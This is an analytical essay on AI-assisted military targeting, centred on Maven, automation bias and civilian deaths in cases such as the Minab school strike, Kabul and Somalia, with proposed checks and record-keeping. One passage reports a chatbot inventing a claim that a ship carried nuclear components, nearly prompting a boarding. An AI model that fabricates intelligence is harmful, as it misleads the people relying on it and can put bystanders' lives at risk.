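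But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, according to a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The designs that work best against automation bias encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Less aversion is therefore a poor measure of success by itself. If a new display makes officers accept more recommendations, its designers still need to show that the officers aren't accepting more wrong ones.

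The large shared screens on the Vincennes could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to look at smaller displays to see whether an aircraft was climbing. After the inquiry, Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and separating vital information from the rest. The same reasoning supports target cards that show the evidence against a label, so that operators can see reasons to doubt it without extra clicks.

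The evidence for training is weaker than one might expect, given how often militaries promise it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) divided 60 people into three groups before a fast-paced surveillance task with an AI partner. One group read documentation about the AI, another practised with it, and the third had no preparation. The most useful information was how the AI made decisions and where it was better or worse than a person. People who practised worked out much of this for themselves, but they understood the AI's internal processes less well and were more willing to take risks. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice, which seems right, though they did not test the combination.

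If reliance on AI is highest among people who know a little about it, as the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests, an hour of slides could move soldiers from wariness to overconfidence. Practice with the system's actual mistakes would probably be a better use of the hour, because it shows reviewers what a plausible false flag looks like. A force could continue the exercise during operations by mixing known false flags into the queue, as airport security services do with images of fake weapons, and removing them before anyone acts. This would keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch.

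### How little time defeats every remedy

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give an example of review working as it should. Software flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons no user could have predicted. A reviewer watches the footage and sees that the man has no weapon, so nothing happens to him. Wood and Rebera argue that experience and good character can make up for much of what users cannot know about a system, but they also describe judgement as a finite resource. The reviewer in their example can use it only because there is time to watch the footage.

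Suppose a reviewer has 72 seconds per decision, the pace implied by the goal for Maven. Suppose also that the reviewer needs 40 seconds to study the plain video and form a view, 30 seconds to read the evidence for and against the label, and five minutes to get an answer from someone with a different source. The first two steps take 70 seconds, which leaves no time for the independent check, the most valuable step. With 20 seconds per decision, the reviewer can't finish studying the video. Better training might shorten some of these steps, but not the wait for another unit to answer.

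Short deadlines may also make people rely more on the machine. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites research showing that automation bias increases under pressure and stress, which are normal in war. In the aircraft experiments, people relied on advice more in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with more hidden features, so the effect can't be attributed to time alone. The experiments also can't show how many errors a military reviewer would catch in 20 seconds, two minutes or 20 minutes, which militaries need to know to decide how many reviewers to employ. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

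The enemy sometimes determines how much time people have to judge a threat. Rogers believed that an aircraft was closing on his ship at five or six miles a minute, and no staffing rule could have given him another hour. But when reviewers have only a minute to judge a building that has stood in the same place for ten years, their own side has usually chosen that pace.

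## How intelligence errors pass through a flag into a strike

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong target if everything on the screen comes from one wrong record. In the opening example, the analyst confirmed that a flatbed truck was a missile launcher partly because an earlier report had linked a shed to a rocket unit. Suppose the unit moved out three years ago and a farmer now keeps pipe in the shed. The record was accurate when someone wrote it but is now out of date. Perhaps another analyst noted the move in a program that the targeting staff don't use. Or perhaps the analyst on duty already suspected the shed, remembered every long object that came out of it and forgot the sacks of fertiliser. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The link may also have only ever been one informant's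 guess. If the database keeps the words "linked to rocket unit" but doesn't mention the informant, nobody who reads the label can tell how weak the evidence is.

A flagging system can pass on all of these errors while working as its engineers intended. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in the Iran war largely performed their tasks as programmed. Software that ranks targets takes many of its facts from existing records, and its list looks new even when those facts are old.

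### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been a military site, and US databases still listed it as one. Walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) takes these details from a Bloomberg investigation published on September 18, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry.

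An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who chose what to strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Torpey and The Decoder both seem to rely on a June Bloomberg story for the 2019 note, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

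The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some of the target data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The Minab entry was therefore unlikely to be the only outdated one.

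Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to CNN's anonymous sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Middle East Eye cites a New York Times report that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

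Vetting, the optional check of the intelligence behind a target, might have exposed the error. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted this site. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

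On February 28, 2026, in the first hour of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school while children were in class. Other missiles hit the neighbouring naval complex at the same time. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. They ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from the attack on the naval complex.

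Counts of the dead differ. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the local prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, though the prosecutor's categories add up to 155. Iranian state media have reported more deaths. AP gives their total as 168, as does the state broadcaster's own *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (PressTV, 2026), but Cohen gives it as 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* (Particle.news) gave an early figure of about 175 to 180. Human Rights Watch (2026) had limited ability to verify a number because it could not safely speak to witnesses or relatives during Iran's internet shutdown. The UN figure is probably the best, because it comes from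 investigators outside both governments and nearly matches the prosecutor's itemised count.

### What officials have said publicly

Almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed sources. US officials have said much less on the record. In March, President Trump said he thought Iran had hit the school. On May 19, Admiral Cooper acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in June that "nobody" had attacked a girls' school on purpose. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might be to blame, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

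Cooper has insisted that humans approved the strike, but that does not explain what the AI tools contributed. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon, citing its investigation, has not answered publicly.

The UN mission concluded that the US failure to update its databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence. It also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, a finding that the White House and the State Department rejected. The mission wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply, so it had no American account of how staff had chosen the target. Although its report is strong evidence about the building, this gap makes it much weaker evidence about the software.

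Within a week, the first two stages of the Pentagon's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the separate inquiry had replaced this stage, because the first review had made clear that the strike needed a thorough investigation by an independent body. The sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used this information to avoid similar mistakes.

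The officer in charge of the inquiry gave Central Command a first version of the report in April. The US official told Cohen that it had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and the events needed further examination. On October 15, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on November 3, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not announced a release date by October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). There was still no sign of the report in early December.

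### What Maven added at Minab

Bloomberg's sources described over-reliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated satellite imagery. They said the pace of the first day also left less time for extra confirmation. Nobody from the civilian protection teams, which the Pentagon had cut heavily, reviewed the site before launch.

Some users relied on Maven too much, expecting it to detect stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Someone who thinks the software has already checked a record's age has less reason to check it, so Maven may have removed a safeguard as well as passing on the error.

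Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true even if people relied on Maven too much, because software that processes wrong data correctly can still make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

The reports' accounts of what people knew are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed explicit warnings that their data was old. If so, misplaced faith in Maven explains less of the decision. Perhaps the commanders ignored the warnings while more junior staff trusted the software. The sources also have interests to protect, since military officials may find it convenient to blame a contractor's product and Palantir would prefer to blame the data. Maven's logs might record what users saw and when, but the Pentagon has not released them.

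US forces might well have hit the school without Maven. Staff working by hand from the same database would have found the same label, and people had already reviewed the building without correcting the label. Maven most clearly added speed, cutting work on target lists from hours to minutes. A slower staff might have left the school off the first day's list or looked at a newer picture. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but public accounts do not show whether the school was among them.

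The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the football pitch and playground markings had appeared. If that is right, a person who studied the imagery without knowing the label might have recognised the school and saved it. The label may therefore have contributed to the strike as much as the age of the imagery did.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

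Military staffs made similar mistakes long before they had Maven. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that July that an intelligence officer had the street address of the headquarters and estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets. Soldiers use this kind of technique to find their way on the ground, but it is far too imprecise for aiming bombs.

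The estimate then became a set of coordinates. Coordinates look equally exact whether they come from a survey or a guess, and later reviewers treated these as established. The reviewers checked them against databases that still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so they found nothing wrong. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but nobody had entered its location in the targeting databases. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and telephoned colleagues in Europe, but the attack went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

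Tenet's account involves no AI flag, and one based on the same databases would not have helped. A confident score might even have made the officer's doubts easier to dismiss. Keeping the source with the label would have been more useful. A reviewer who read "position estimated from street numbers, not confirmed" in the target folder would have known what to check.

Chatbots can produce a label with no source. Torpey describes an episode, reported in September 2026, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. The investigators in 1999 could trace the wrong coordinates to an officer with a map, but an invented claim has no source to trace. A missing source is therefore a useful warning if the software displays it.

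### The drone strike in Kabul

The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021, is a clearer case of confirmation bias. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces were expecting another attack. Intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city, and analysts followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He stopped at a place that the analysts associated with Islamic State, gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers, which the analysts took for explosives but which seem to have held water. A US missile killed Ahmadi and nine relatives, including seven children, at his home.

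Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to errors in execution combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but thought the child was easy to miss in real time. The bias continued after the strike, when commanders at first treated a second explosion as a sign that the car had contained a bomb. Investigators later thought a gas cylinder was a more likely cause.

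Eight hours of watching would have made a mistake less likely only if the analysts saw things that distinguished a bomber from an aid worker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 2 percent chance at the start that this Corolla belonged to the bomber. The analysts then saw the driver make several stops, carry passengers and load heavy containers. If these three observations were independent and each was 1.2 times as likely for a bomber as for an aid worker, together they would raise the chance to only 3.4 percent. Analysts who were already suspicious might treat each one as five times as likely for a bomber, and would get 72 percent from the same video.

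Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), recommended listing several explanations and looking for evidence that would rule some of them out. The advice is sensible, but the evidence that it works is weak. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use Heuer's method or not, and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent.

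The official accounts of the Kabul strike mention no AI flag. A flag could have made matters worse by giving a high score to a car that matched the description and had stopped at a suspicious address. Software could also have helped by estimating how many other white Corollas in Kabul had made similar stops that day, which analysts watching a single car could not know. The check most likely to have stopped the attack would have been a second group of people assigned to find an innocent explanation, ideally people who had not heard the original suspicion. Said recommended something similar. This check would have taken time, but the analysts had been following the car since the morning.

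### The vehicle in Barisha

In the Syrian village of Barisha, the software apparently detected a real vehicle. One night in October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the labourers' vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third labourer, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

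The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

The flag contributed more here than at Minab. At Minab, the school was already in a database, but here the commander might never have known about the vehicle without the detection. If the software's task was to find vehicles, the detection was correct. The error was in treating the vehicle as a threat, and the public accounts do not show who did so or what evidence they had. Shabibi calls the attack "AI-powered", which is too strong because a person ordered the strike, although the detection seems to have led to it.

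Software that notices what people miss will find more passing labourers as well as more fighters. During a night raid, a commander who suddenly hears of an unexpected vehicle may assume it is hostile. Keeping a camera on it for a few more minutes might have shown that it was only driving through the village. Whether the commander could safely have waited depends on what the vehicle was doing and how close it was to the American troops, and the unreleased review may contain the answer.

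### Expiry dates, map checks and other remedies

No single check would have stopped all four attacks. The table gives a rough judgement of what each would have done.

| Check | Minab | Belgrade | Kabul | Barisha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on records | Probably, if commanders could not bypass them | Perhaps, if the embassy's old entry had expired | No | No |
| Automatic comparison with public maps and directories | Very likely | Likely, with a current list of embassies | No | No |
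| One search across all analysts' notes | Likely | Perhaps | No | No |
| Source and method shown beside each label | Perhaps | Likely | Perhaps | Unclear |
| Fresh identification by someone who has not seen the label | Likely | Perhaps | Likely | Only if there was time |

An expiry date would keep a record off the strike list after a set period until someone confirmed it with newer evidence. The period should depend on the target, since a runway usually remains a runway for decades but a rented house can change hands in a week. If the reports about Minab are right, a warning alone is not enough, because commanders in a hurry can bypass it. The system would have to block the target until an analyst attached a recent picture or a named senior officer gave a written reason for going ahead without one. The picture has to be new, because otherwise analysts could renew a record with the same image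 that misled them the first time.

Checking expired target records against recent images need not take long. Suppose 400 of 1,000 first-day targets have expired records, and an analyst needs half an hour to check each one. The work would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. A force that chooses when to start a war can usually find that time. It would be harder in the third week, with new targets arriving every hour.

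Some targeting experts hope that software will check target lists against public services such as Google Maps. It could look up every school, clinic, place of worship and embassy within, say, 100 metres of each target's coordinates, and send any match to an analyst. Suppose that five targets on a list of 1,000 are really schools, that the map shows four of them, and that another 100 targets merely have a school or clinic nearby. Analysts would get 104 alerts, of which four would reveal a wrong target. If each alert takes an analyst half an hour to check, 52 hours of work could save four schools. A false alarm here only takes up an analyst's time, but the same precision of under 4 percent would be dreadful in a system that nominated people for attack.

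The fifth school shows the weakness of this method. Public maps are poor in many places where wars happen, and a reviewer might take the absence of an alert as proof that a building is military. An enemy could also add a fake school to a map to protect a barracks. A match should therefore lead to a closer look, not automatic removal from the target list, and the absence of a match should not count as confirmation that a building is military. Old satellite images can fill some gaps. Human Rights Watch, which has no access to classified intelligence, reviewed about 40 public images of the Minab site spanning 25 years and published its findings a week after the strike.

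Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a check that some users had wrongly assumed they already had. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. How much they help will depend on which records the software can read. A search limited to the official target database would still have missed the 2019 note, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to that database. The new features could also encourage more of the reliance that Bloomberg's sources criticised, unless users know which errors the software can't find.

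All these checks need people who understand targets, and the US military has been short of them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

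## Do flagging systems raise or lower civilian harm?

A shortage of people to check targets matters most when real threats are rare, because even a good detector then produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose software scans 100,000 vehicles and buildings, 500 of which are threats. It correctly flags 450 of the threats (90 percent) and wrongly flags 4,975 of the other 99,500 objects (5 percent). Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8 percent.

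A careful reviewer then checks the flags, removing 90 percent of the false alarms and keeping 95 percent of the correct flags. This removes almost 4,500 false alarms, but the approved list still contains more wrong targets (about 498) than correct ones (about 428).

Even this result assumes that the reviewer is as good at spotting the software's mistakes as at judging other objects. A force that measured the reviewer's skill on ordinary traffic may have overestimated how well the reviewer can do this. The false alarms are the civilian objects that look most like threats, such as trucks loaded with pipe, and a person may mistake them for threats for the same reason that the software flagged them. Automation bias would add to the reviewer's errors. If the reviewer removes only half of the false alarms, 2,488 remain.

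A second reviewer helps a great deal, but only with different evidence from the first.

| Who has checked the flags | Correct flags left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| One reviewer | 428 | 498 | 46% |
| One reviewer, often fooled by what fooled the software | 428 | 2,488 | 15% |
| Two reviewers with different evidence | 406 | 50 | 89% |

The extra checking also increases the number of missed threats. With two reviewers, 94 of the 500 threats go undetected or unapproved, and some of those may kill people, including civilians on the other side of the front.

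Staff who work without the software make mistakes too, so poor precision does not by itself mean that the software has increased civilian harm. Suppose staff would have attacked 100 targets without it, 20 of them wrong. With the software they attack 400, of which 10 percent, or 40, are wrong. The number of wrong targets has doubled even though the error rate has halved. Judging whether flagging systems spare civilians therefore requires figures from real wars for both the harm per strike and the number of strikes.

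### Somalia before and after Maven

Rough before-and-after figures exist for Somalia. Project Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces worked, in December 2017, according to *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In The Intercept, Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes from the two years before that date with those from the two years after.

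| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths rose by 54, from 25 to 79. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 deaths come from the higher rate per strike, but some of those also depend on the larger number of strikes. If the military had carried out only 64 strikes, as in the earlier period, the new rate would have added eight deaths. To hold deaths at 25 over 153 strikes, the military would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58 percent.

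The change in the rate could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide roughly one time in four. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a few attacks can cause most of the deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has accepted killing more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) gives a minimum of 258 civilian deaths for the entire Yemen campaign, in which US forces struck more than 1,000 targets.

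The increase in strikes is too large to be due to chance, but the rules for strikes had changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Until then, officers had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the attack would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration also allowed officers further down the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

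Looser rules alone could explain both the additional strikes and a higher rate of harm. Maven, which the Pentagon built partly to find more targets faster, could also have contributed. A month-by-month count would help separate the two. The "before" period includes about nine months under the new rules, so if strikes had already jumped by the summer of 2017, Maven cannot have started the rise.

The same before-and-after comparison would probably make Maven appear to have reduced civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Maven arrived there in December 2017 as well, as Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of the investigation. The battles for Mosul and Raqqa, among the deadliest of the war against Islamic State, had ended earlier that year, so a later fall in civilian deaths would not show that the software had saved anyone. The rise in Somalia is weak evidence against Maven for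 the same reason.

Human error caused some of the deaths in the later period. A US strike in Somalia in April 2018 killed a woman and a child whom the team had mistaken for an adult man, according to an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023). The team was working under the loosened rules and never established how many people it had killed. It isn't publicly known whether Maven had any part in that attack.

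The death counts are also uncertain. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes in one region near Mogadishu, when US Africa Command was claiming that its air strikes had killed no civilians. Airwars' totals are minimums, and they may have become more complete as journalists and researchers paid more attention to the campaign, which would exaggerate the increase.

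Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The article still states that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The Somalia figures support that statement, but they are also compatible with Maven having prevented some deaths in a campaign that looser rules had made much more dangerous.

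### Maven's reported accuracy

Measuring the software directly would avoid some of these problems. According to Manson's book, which Shabibi quotes, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But people also seem to have worried least about errors there. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

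By 2024 the results were better but still below human performance. Bloomberg reported that year that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. US officials told Bloomberg that the software's accuracy could fall below 30 percent in some conditions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys cause problems for the software, as do deserts like that of western Iraq, where the weather can quickly change how the landscape looks.

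These figures are out of date. Computer vision has improved since 2024, and the Maven Smart System combines it with many other sources. Journalists were still quoting the old figures in 2026, and more recent claims about Maven's errors have tended not to include numbers. In March, Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the capacity for error could be reined in "rather well", and added that this needed continual testing.

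A newer percentage would be useful only with a definition. If "30 percent accuracy" means that the software finds 30 of 100 tanks and flags nothing else, it is a bad tool for the army but creates no false alarms. If it means that only 30 of every 100 flagged objects are tanks, the other 70 are false alarms that people have to catch. The comparison with soldiers seems to be of the first kind, since it concerns how often the software and the soldiers recognised a tank. It does not show how often either mistook a tractor for one.

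Neither kind of accuracy accounts for bystanders, who can be killed even when the target is labelled correctly. On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and one missile hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. It killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had stepped out of his house after hearing noise overhead.

### The pace of strikes in Iran

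If the main problem in Somalia was the number of strikes, the war with Iran raises the same concern on a much larger scale, with 1,000 targets on the first day. O'Connor writes that the figure had reached 13,000 by the one-month mark, but the official counts are lower. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 targets by March 28, the 29th day, and the April 6 edition, issued on the 38th day, lists more than 13,000. That is about 380 a day for the first 29 days and about 220 a day for the next nine.

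Airwars conservatively estimated that the United States and Israel together hit 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours of their campaign. It could find no recent campaign by either country that had started so fast. The US-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit just over 3,000 targets. Before October 2023, air forces rarely reported hitting more than 250 in a day.

AI probably contributed less to the first day's pace than readers might infer from the number of targets. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, US forces worked from a target list that Central Command had kept for a long time. Maven may have ranked and assigned those targets, but staff did not have to find 1,000 new ones overnight. Target-finding software also cannot speed up a campaign that is short of munitions or safe airspace. The pace eased after the first day, probably because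 the military was conserving long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It picked up again between the seventh and tenth days, when American aircraft could fly over much of Iran and drop cheaper bombs.

It may have mattered more for targets that appeared during the fighting. *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (Shafaq News, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted 4,000 of these dynamic targets among the 13,000. That is more than 100 a day, and staff have the least time to check them.

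The share of strikes that began with a flag is not public. An opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), attributes almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran to Maven. But the Reuters report it links to is dated March 20, before the campaign had reached that number.

A joint brief by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2026), Airwars and Human Rights Activists in Iran reports that American and Israeli air strikes killed at least 1,443 civilians, including at least 217 children, between February 28 and March 23. On March 9, almost 400 strikes killed at least 252 civilians. The brief attributes the deaths to outdated or faulty intelligence, as at Minab, but also to inadequate warnings and the use of explosive weapons in crowded areas, neither of which better detection would have fixed.

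### Possible signs of reduced harm

Supporters of these systems could point out that the death toll in Iran was low relative to the number of targets. The comparison below uses Airwars' figures for the earlier campaigns and the army's count of up to 15,000 targets for Gaza.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Civilian deaths recorded | Deaths per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, first month, 2023 | Up to 15,000 | Over 6,000 | 0.4 or more |
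| Israel in Lebanon, first day of escalation, 2024 | 1,600 | At least 271 | About 0.17 |
| US in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | Over 1,000 | At least 258 | About 0.26 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days, 2025 | 900 | Over 200 | About 0.22 |
| US and Israel in Iran, first 24 days, 2026 | Roughly 9,000 by the US alone | At least 1,443 | 0.16 or less |

The 9,000 is an estimate based on the campaign's average pace. Adding Israel's targets would lower the last rate further. If US forces had kept to the Yemen rate, 9,000 targets would have meant more than 2,300 deaths.

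This evidence is suggestive at best. Iran's internet connectivity had dropped to about 1 percent of normal, so monitors probably missed more deaths there than in the other campaigns. Armies also count targets differently, and one that lists ten buildings on a base as ten targets will have a lower rate than one that lists the base once. Fewer civilians live near a radar site in the desert than near an apartment block in Gaza. Above all, the table has no campaign without AI, because both militaries had targeting software throughout. The same army's rate in Gaza was more than twice its rate in Lebanon a year later, which suggests that terrain and rules matter a great deal.

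Palantir told Shabibi more generally that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but its published reply gave no figures. The civilian protection centre's Maven-based tool for mapping civilians is a more plausible example of such protection, but The Intercept does not report how many people the tool has spared.

The benefits of flagging systems may be harder to see than the harm, because monitoring groups cannot record a strike that a commander calls off after software shows a family in a courtyard. Supporters could therefore be right and still have little public evidence to cite. The military could supply that evidence by counting the attacks that commanders cancelled or changed because of a flag, and checking how often staff had already noticed the flagged danger themselves.

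### Records that would answer the question

Even the military may be unable to say which strikes involved AI. After the attacks of February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a condolence letter. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the role of AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in targeting, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

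Jessica Dorsey told The Independent for *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the answer implies the military isn't keeping records of its targeting assessments. Her reading goes somewhat further than the answer itself, since the logs may exist without anyone having matched them to the strike. In either case, the inquiry into al-Rawi's death did not establish what the software had contributed. The same spokesperson said the inquiry had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage.

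This inquiry seems to have been typical. Airwars has examined American civilian harm assessments, including more than 1,000 that the Pentagon released to The New York Times in 2022. None covered the technology used to choose the target. The assessments were meant to determine whether an attack had harmed civilians, which meant the military could acknowledge a death without explaining how the target got on the list.

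Information about civilian deaths has also become scarcer. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and harm assessments in 2025, though it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by December 3. Admiral Cooper admitted in May that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on Iranian hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties from the January attack on Venezuela, it learned that the responsible command had no system for receiving it.

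An analysis that could settle the question would need the following for each strike:

- whether software or a person first nominated the target, and whether the flag came before or after other intelligence
- what separate evidence the reviewers used, and how long they had
- how many civilian deaths staff expected, and how many an investigation found
- which rules on approval and civilian casualties applied that day

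It would also need the flags that reviewers rejected and the attacks that commanders cancelled. Without them, nobody can calculate precision or count the people a flag may have saved. The military could release most of this as monthly totals for each type of target.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a rule that would produce some of this information. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would suspend the system in comparable missions while independent reviewers examined the data and approvals, and the public would get an explanation. This would help explain a disaster like Minab, but it would not show whether the software makes ordinary strikes safer, because a rate of harm cannot be calculated from disasters alone.

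A fair comparison also needs similar strikes with and without AI. If staff use Maven mostly for fleeting targets in towns, where strikes endanger civilians under any method, and find fixed radar sites by hand, comparing the two groups would make the software look worse than it is. If commands receive a new feature at different times, preferably in random order, analysts can compare those that have it with those still waiting, as long as the rules of engagement stay the same. A force could also run the software on past cases whose outcomes investigators have established, to see which civilians it would have flagged as threats and which threats it would have missed.

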